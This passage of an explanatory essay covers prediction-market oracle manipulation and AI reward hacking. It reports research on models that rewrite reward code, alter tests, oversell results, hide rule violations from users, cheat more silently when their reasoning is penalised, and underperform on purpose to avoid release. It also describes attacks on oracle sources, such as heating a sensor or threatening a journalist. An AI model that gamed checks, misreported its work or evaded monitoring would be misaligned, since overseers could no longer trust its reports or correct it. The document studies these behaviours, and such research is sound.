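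Even a pass can overstate how safe the oracle is, because the calculation assumes that attackers lose all the stake they used. Under UMA's rules, attackers who win the vote with a false answer keep all their tokens and collect fines from the voters who told the truth. They lose money only if the token's price falls. If they stake tokens worth $10 million and the price falls by 30%, they lose $3 million, so any larger gain makes the attack profitable.

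All holders share the loss when the token's price falls, so a voter with 1% of the tokens bears 1% of the total loss but keeps everything gained on their own bets. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, adds that an attack that lowers the token's price makes the next attack cheaper.

Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone appeal to a trusted reviewer after the payout. The reviewer can't reverse the payout but can take the stake of voters who supported a wrong answer and use it to compensate people who lost money. Voters would also receive a reward for checking the evidence. In simulations where checking cost each voter about $1, a total reward of $120 was enough for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake. At $4 per voter, the total reward needed was about $480, still less than one forfeited bond.

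The security proof assumes that someone appeals every false result, that the reviewer is always right and that each question has a clear answer. The design therefore still depends on a trusted reviewer, though only for appeals.

### Voters who have placed bets

Wall Street Journal reporters Osipovich and Kessler (2026) write in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that nothing prevents UMA's voters from betting on the questions they judge. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that a Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

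A few voters also hold most of the voting power. When *SoK* appeared, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65%. The owners of those 13 wallets could decide any question by voting together, without buying tokens or bribing anyone.

These numbers don't show how often a voter's bets changed a result, since a voter who had bet on the outcome may have joined an honest majority. They may also understate the problem, because one person can vote from several wallets and bet from an account that nobody has linked to them.

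The best-known case is a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025, which drew about $7 million in trading. In March, someone proposed "yes" although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters approved it. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies one "yes" voter as BornTooLate.eth, who held about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest stakes. According to cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a "market failure".

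People who held "yes" contracts won money that should have gone to the other side. But the report on BornTooLate.eth found no large profit for any participant, so the case is weak evidence of manipulation for profit and better evidence that voters can approve an answer the market's operator considers premature. *SoK* suggests how this can happen without a bribe. If large holders openly support a wrong answer early, other voters may follow them to avoid a fine.

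### When the question has no clear answer

Defenders of disputed verdicts often blame the market's wording. That defence is weak for the Ukraine market, because Polymarket itself said nobody had confirmed a deal. It is stronger for a market with over $200 million in trading on whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, recount that he wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA's voters decided it wasn't. Traders complained that a few token holders had too much power, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

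Traders had a similar argument in December 2025 over a market on the release of US government files about UFOs. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

Everyone could see Zelenskyy's jacket, so better evidence wouldn't have settled that dispute. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that voters on such questions may have no obvious answer to coordinate on. Asking them to choose the fair answer doesn't help, because people disagree about fairness too. A voter who wants to avoid a fine then has good reason to follow the largest holders.

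Market creators can publish clarifications while people are still trading. Nechepurenko counted 1,549, most of them issued before anyone had proposed an answer. Under Polymarket's documentation, a clarification can't change the basic intent of a question, but it can still determine who wins. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* describes a dispute that followed one. Clarifications make the vote more predictable, but they give creators power over the meaning of a bet after people have put money on it.

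### Attacking the source

Many contracts avoid some arguments over the outcome by naming a published source, such as a news report or a weather station's readings. Voters then only have to read the source, but anyone who can change it can change the payout.

In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, received threats over his report about a missile on which people had placed bets. The report could help determine who got paid, though it couldn't change where the missile had landed. A journalist may have no stake in the bet and receive nothing from the market, but threats create a stake by making an accurate report dangerous to its author. If the journalist gave in and misreported the event, voters who faithfully followed the named source would approve the false report.

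Also in 2026, someone reportedly heated a weather sensor to win bets on the temperature. This is record tampering if the bet is on the actual temperature, but if the contract pays on whatever the station records, the heated reading is itself the event, much like a price that someone has pushed up on an exchange. Under either kind of bet, people who rely on the reading are misled about the weather.

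A bet on the day's highest temperature is especially easy to manipulate, because one brief reading can decide it. If someone warms a sensor by 5 degrees for ten minutes at the hottest time of day, the recorded maximum rises by up to 5 degrees, but the 24-hour average rises by only about 0.03 degrees. A contract could reduce this risk by using the 24-hour average or the median of several stations.

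News reports are harder to combine. A contract can require several outlets to agree, so threatening one journalist is no longer enough to change the result. But outlets often repeat each other's reports, and if they disagree, the question goes back to the voters.

### Letting AI models decide

An AI model can read a contract's rules, search for evidence and give a verdict for a few cents. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions with known answers, giving all three the same search results. In one arrangement, the models voted separately and confident answers counted for more. In another, they read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers.

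| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 59% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Separate votes, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate | About 76% |

Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. Debate made the results worse because models that were confident but wrong persuaded others to abandon correct answers.

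All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. On the rest, the weighted vote was right about 71% of the time. Kota therefore proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the others to people.

At Polymarket's size, even an error rate of 2.1% would produce about 3,400 mistakes among 159,447 automatic verdicts, twice the number of disputes that Nechepurenko counted. A market could reduce the damage by treating the model's verdict as a proposal that people can still challenge.

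Kota also cites trials by two oracle providers. Chainlink tested a model that answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84–85% of questions on politics and cryptocurrency. UMA's bot was correct about 90% of the time and cost half a cent per question.

Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 markets, all of them disputed, and compared the answers with UMA's final results. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 89.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0% and GPT-4o on 78.4%. These scores measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, so a model that repeated a false verdict would have scored a point for it. The researchers also relied on the prompt to stop the models from using information published after the vote, so some may have found the result online.

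Kota and Wen and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer factual mistakes. A question about a suit would still be ambiguous, but better models might apply the same reading more consistently than a changing group of voters.

### When the judge also trades

A model that both trades and settles bets has the same conflict of interest as a UMA voter who has bet on the outcome. Liu and colleagues point out that once the true answer is clear, contracts on the other answer become almost worthless. The model could buy 10,000 of them at 2 cents each, for $200, and then collect $10,000 by ruling for the wrong answer.

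Such a model could profit from its errors without being dishonest. Suppose it misreads a rule and concludes that the answer is "yes" when it should be "no". It buys "yes" contracts at 5 cents because they look cheap, then gives that answer as its verdict and receives a dollar for each. Its trading record makes it look like an excellent forecaster. If developers use those profits as a training reward, they reinforce the misreading. Della Penna's rule against a provider writing its own answer key is meant to prevent this.

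Keeping the model out of the market wouldn't be enough if other traders could run a copy. They could bet on the copy's answers, so the price would become a forecast of the model's verdict. Traders who found a question that the model gets wrong would have a reason not to report the error. They could also publish misleading pages for the model to find, and a page that led one copy to the wrong verdict would probably do the same to the others. A market could keep its choice of model secret until the bets close, or draw at random from models by different developers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

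A model has no tokens to lose, so the market has to make the company that runs it pay for a false verdict. As with audits of the repair agent, if human reviewers check one verdict in ten, the company has to put up a bond of at least nine times its possible profit of $9,800, or $88,200. It would lose the same bond over an honest mistake unless the reviewers could distinguish mistakes from deliberate false verdicts.

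## How AI agents report on their own work

The small networks in REALab learned to tamper because they could do so throughout training. Language models learn what tests, logs and supervisors are before reward training begins, so they might tamper in a task where tampering has never been rewarded.

### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of this. Researchers gave language models a series of tasks, each with a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the first, a model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, it could edit a copy of the code that computed its own reward. The researchers trained models only on the earlier tasks, then observed what they did in the final one.

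After the series of tasks, the models rewrote their reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those they also hid what they had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is very probably below 0.003%.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the models not to flatter users made tampering much rarer, but they still tampered more often than the model trained only to be helpful. Adding ordinary training for helpful, honest and harmless answers made no significant difference.

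Anthropic made no claim about how often models in everyday use would do this. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models that they were in training, and given them a private space to plan in. The experiment also can't settle the dispute between Turner and Cohen about whether trained agents seek reward. Although the final task offered a source of reward that the models had never used, a model that had merely learned a habit of editing files would have produced the same counts as one that sought a higher reward.

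### Cheating on hard tasks

A year later, researchers found similar behaviour in models that nobody had deliberately trained to cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests, mainly of OpenAI's model o3, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Instead of solving a problem, o3 sometimes changed the tests or scoring code, or found the answer that the scoring program used to check its work.

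An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder.

The true rates may be higher. METR searched for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts, and people then reviewed the suspicious runs. When METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, they found five cases in total, but only two were found by both.

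Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times.

| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help medical research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, a difference of 10 percentage points amounts to only two runs and could easily be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

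o3 received no reward for its score in the tests. METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training, when high scores did bring reward, and then cheated in similar tasks.

Most of this was record tampering without misreporting, because o3 usually described what it had done. A repair agent that behaved the same way would forge the log and mention the forgery in its notes. A company that paid based on the log alone would lose its money, but anyone who read the notes would learn what had happened.

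*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects later cases. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. It later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main software tasks, and did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

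In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. According to Rogero, OpenAI had discovered earlier that month that its models had been exploiting one of its internal systems for over two months. OpenAI closed the gaps they had used but continued the training, which could have reinforced any cheating it hadn't noticed.

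Rogero cites mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. They generally did in two comparisons, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and they cheated less in a third.

### What models learn from cheating

An agent that learns to cheat on its tests may also become less honest elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in November 2025 using reinforcement learning similar to the kind it uses to train its commercial models. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to cheat became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

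The 2024 experiment led models through increasingly serious kinds of cheating. The later results suggest that this progression isn't necessary, because learning to cheat on tasks can lead to other kinds of misconduct. If a company rewards its repair agent for forged logs, the agent may therefore also give false answers about its other work.

One remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model may still exploit a faulty test, but it is then following instructions, so the reward doesn't teach it to break rules. Anthropic found that this reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why it works, that later research found gaps in it, and that the researchers recommend it only as one defence among several.

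### How often agents cheat or make false claims

A simple way to measure cheating is to give an agent a task with no legitimate solution. Any passing result must be false, and the honest response is to report failure. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates.

| Impossible task and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
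|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every case and responded better to instructions. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the interface tasks when told not to cheat. These rates are much higher than users should expect on ordinary work, because most tasks have a legitimate solution. The rates also don't measure false reports, since a model can cheat and then admit it.

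According to Rogero, the research group Transluce searched records of real coding work for agents that lied about their success, which it called overselling, and for agents that weakened monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the transcripts were severe cases, meaning the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher's account from April 2026, also describes agents overselling their work. The author often gave agents very difficult, hard-to-check tasks and let them run for a long time without supervision, and warns that this probably made the problem more common and more visible. An agent's report also matters more under these conditions, because people who can't easily check the work have to rely on what the agent says.

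Test results may also differ from behaviour in real use because models can recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. It found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If models cheat less when they suspect a test, the measured rates of cheating are too low.

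### Telling a lie from a mistake

Suppose the repair agent writes, "I checked the service this morning and it was up," when the service had gone down overnight and was still down. If the agent misread the log, it made a mistake. If it read about the outage and understood it, it lied. If it never opened the log, "it was up" may be an honest guess, but "I checked" is a misreport. That would be true even if the service had stayed up.

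If an agent reports on a log it never opened or a test it never ran, a company can detect the lie by checking a record of the agent's commands that the agent can't edit. The company doesn't need to know what the agent believes. If the agent did read what it misreports, the company needs other evidence to tell a misreading from a lie.

One method is to ask the model. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This shows that o3 could recognise that the plan was wrong, so an inability to understand the task doesn't explain the cheating. But the answers don't prove that it considered the user's intention while making the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it may have misunderstood those tasks.

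Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can provide more direct evidence. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged an explicit rule and a way to follow it. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user, and discussed the concealment in its reasoning. This behaviour can't have been a mistake, but one case doesn't show how common it is.

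With OpenAI's help, METR also tested whether a program could find such reasoning. The program searched o3's responses to 2,752 earlier requests, and people confirmed that the reasoning it flagged discussed cheating. In another study that Rogero cites, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often treating the cheat as a legitimate way to solve the problem. An agent may therefore know what it did without having concluded that the action was wrong.

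Some cases remain ambiguous. METR excluded one task from its counts because o3 might have forgotten which operations the instructions prohibited. On another task, the agent often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available, and METR counted these attempts as cheating.

Researchers can also change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes, since a genuine mistake shouldn't depend on what the grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did this with o3 by training it to hold different assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then giving it tasks where these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grading program, and increasingly so as training progressed.

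This is also some evidence against a broad reading of Turner's argument that trained agents don't generally seek reward, because a fixed habit wouldn't change when the model learned something new about its grader. But the model may have treated the grader's preferences as the best description of its task, without wanting reward for its own sake.

### Punishing what the model admits

Models often write about their cheating, so developers might penalise them whenever they do. METR warned in 2025 that this could teach models to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

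Suppose a model earns a reward of 0.3 on average by working honestly and 1 by taking a shortcut, and some shortcuts carry a penalty of 0.9.

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty if the reasoning mentions the shortcut | Penalty for every shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

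Penalizing a model for every shortcut makes honest work its best choice, but penalizing it only for mentioning shortcuts makes it best to take them silently. The model doesn't have to plan to stay silent. If it mentions its shortcuts only some of the time, the attempts where it doesn't mention them receive more reward, so training makes silence more common.

Google reported a case like this in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

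During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

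Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It's weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which might have increased anyway because it earned reward.

The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts when the run ended, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor. But the penalty had made the reasoning a less reliable record. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

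Penalising every shortcut would avoid the problem, but developers would need another way to detect shortcuts the model doesn't report. METR suggests using the model's admissions to find faults in the scoring code, then repairing the code instead of punishing the model. The repaired code no longer rewards the shortcut, whether or not the model mentions it.

### Rewarding a second report

Another approach is to reward the model for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answers a request and then writes a report called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and identifies any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the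 answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model disobeyed an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of its answers. The share of violations it didn't confess was higher, because it didn't disobey in every answer. If it had disobeyed in half of them, for example, it would have left about 9% of the violations unconfessed. OpenAI found that most of these failures to confess came from confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

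The judge that scores the confessions isn't told what really happened. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty can still be the easiest way to get a high score. In its example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns a higher expected reward. Even if the model could also fool the confession judge half the time by denying that it cheated, it would do better to confess if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. The judge is likely to do so when the cheating is obvious, because the model can point to the evidence and the judge has to check only one claim.

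The argument is weaker for subtle tampering. If the judge would accept a false denial 99% of the time but misunderstand 10% of honest explanations, the model earns an average reward of 0.99 by denying and 0.9 by confessing. Confession training then rewards whatever the judge will accept, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Training on tampering that developers already know about could help, but only if the model's honesty generalizes to cases nobody has discovered.

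Further training had little effect on confessions after good behaviour, which were already mostly accurate. Barak and colleagues found that when the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken, instead of reporting that it was unsure. The method also works when the model produces no written reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning still has advantages over relying on its confessions. Barak and colleagues compared the two on tasks that measured whether a hint or bias had influenced a model, and a monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning. They note that these tasks didn't suit confessions well, but also that a confession answers a fixed set of questions and may omit a problem nobody thought to ask about.

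### Whether the two rewards stay separate

OpenAI tested this separation of rewards by having the same weak judge score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to make its answers look correct to the judge, so they scored better while getting worse. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. So in this experiment, the pressure to deceive the judge in the answers didn't spread to the confessions.

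The experiment involved an obvious kind of failure and relatively little training. It also didn't make the model's first report honest, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose misconduct rather than prevent it. Suppose the repair agent gets a reward of 1 for reporting "up" and another 1 for an honest confession. After an outage, it gets 1 in total if it reports "down" and confirms this in its confession, but 2 if it reports "up" and then confesses to lying.

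If the company takes back the reward for a false report once the agent confesses, lying and confessing earns only 1, while lying and denying it earns 1 plus whatever the agent can expect from fooling the confession judge. The agent then has an incentive to lie in the second report, as it did in the first. To keep confessions honest, the company has to keep rewarding some lies it knows about, or find evidence of them that doesn't depend on the confession.

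The reward for confessing could also affect how an agent does the task. An agent rewarded for clear confessions might gain by breaking rules in ways that are easy to explain, just as a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by crashing a server. OpenAI reduces this risk by using the confession reward to train only the confession, so that reward doesn't reinforce the actions that came before it. This may not be enough for an agent that plans to maximise its total reward, because such an agent can foresee the confession reward while it is still working on the task.

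A confession can also have consequences outside training. In one test that Barak and colleagues used, the model learned that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training. The researchers read them and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.
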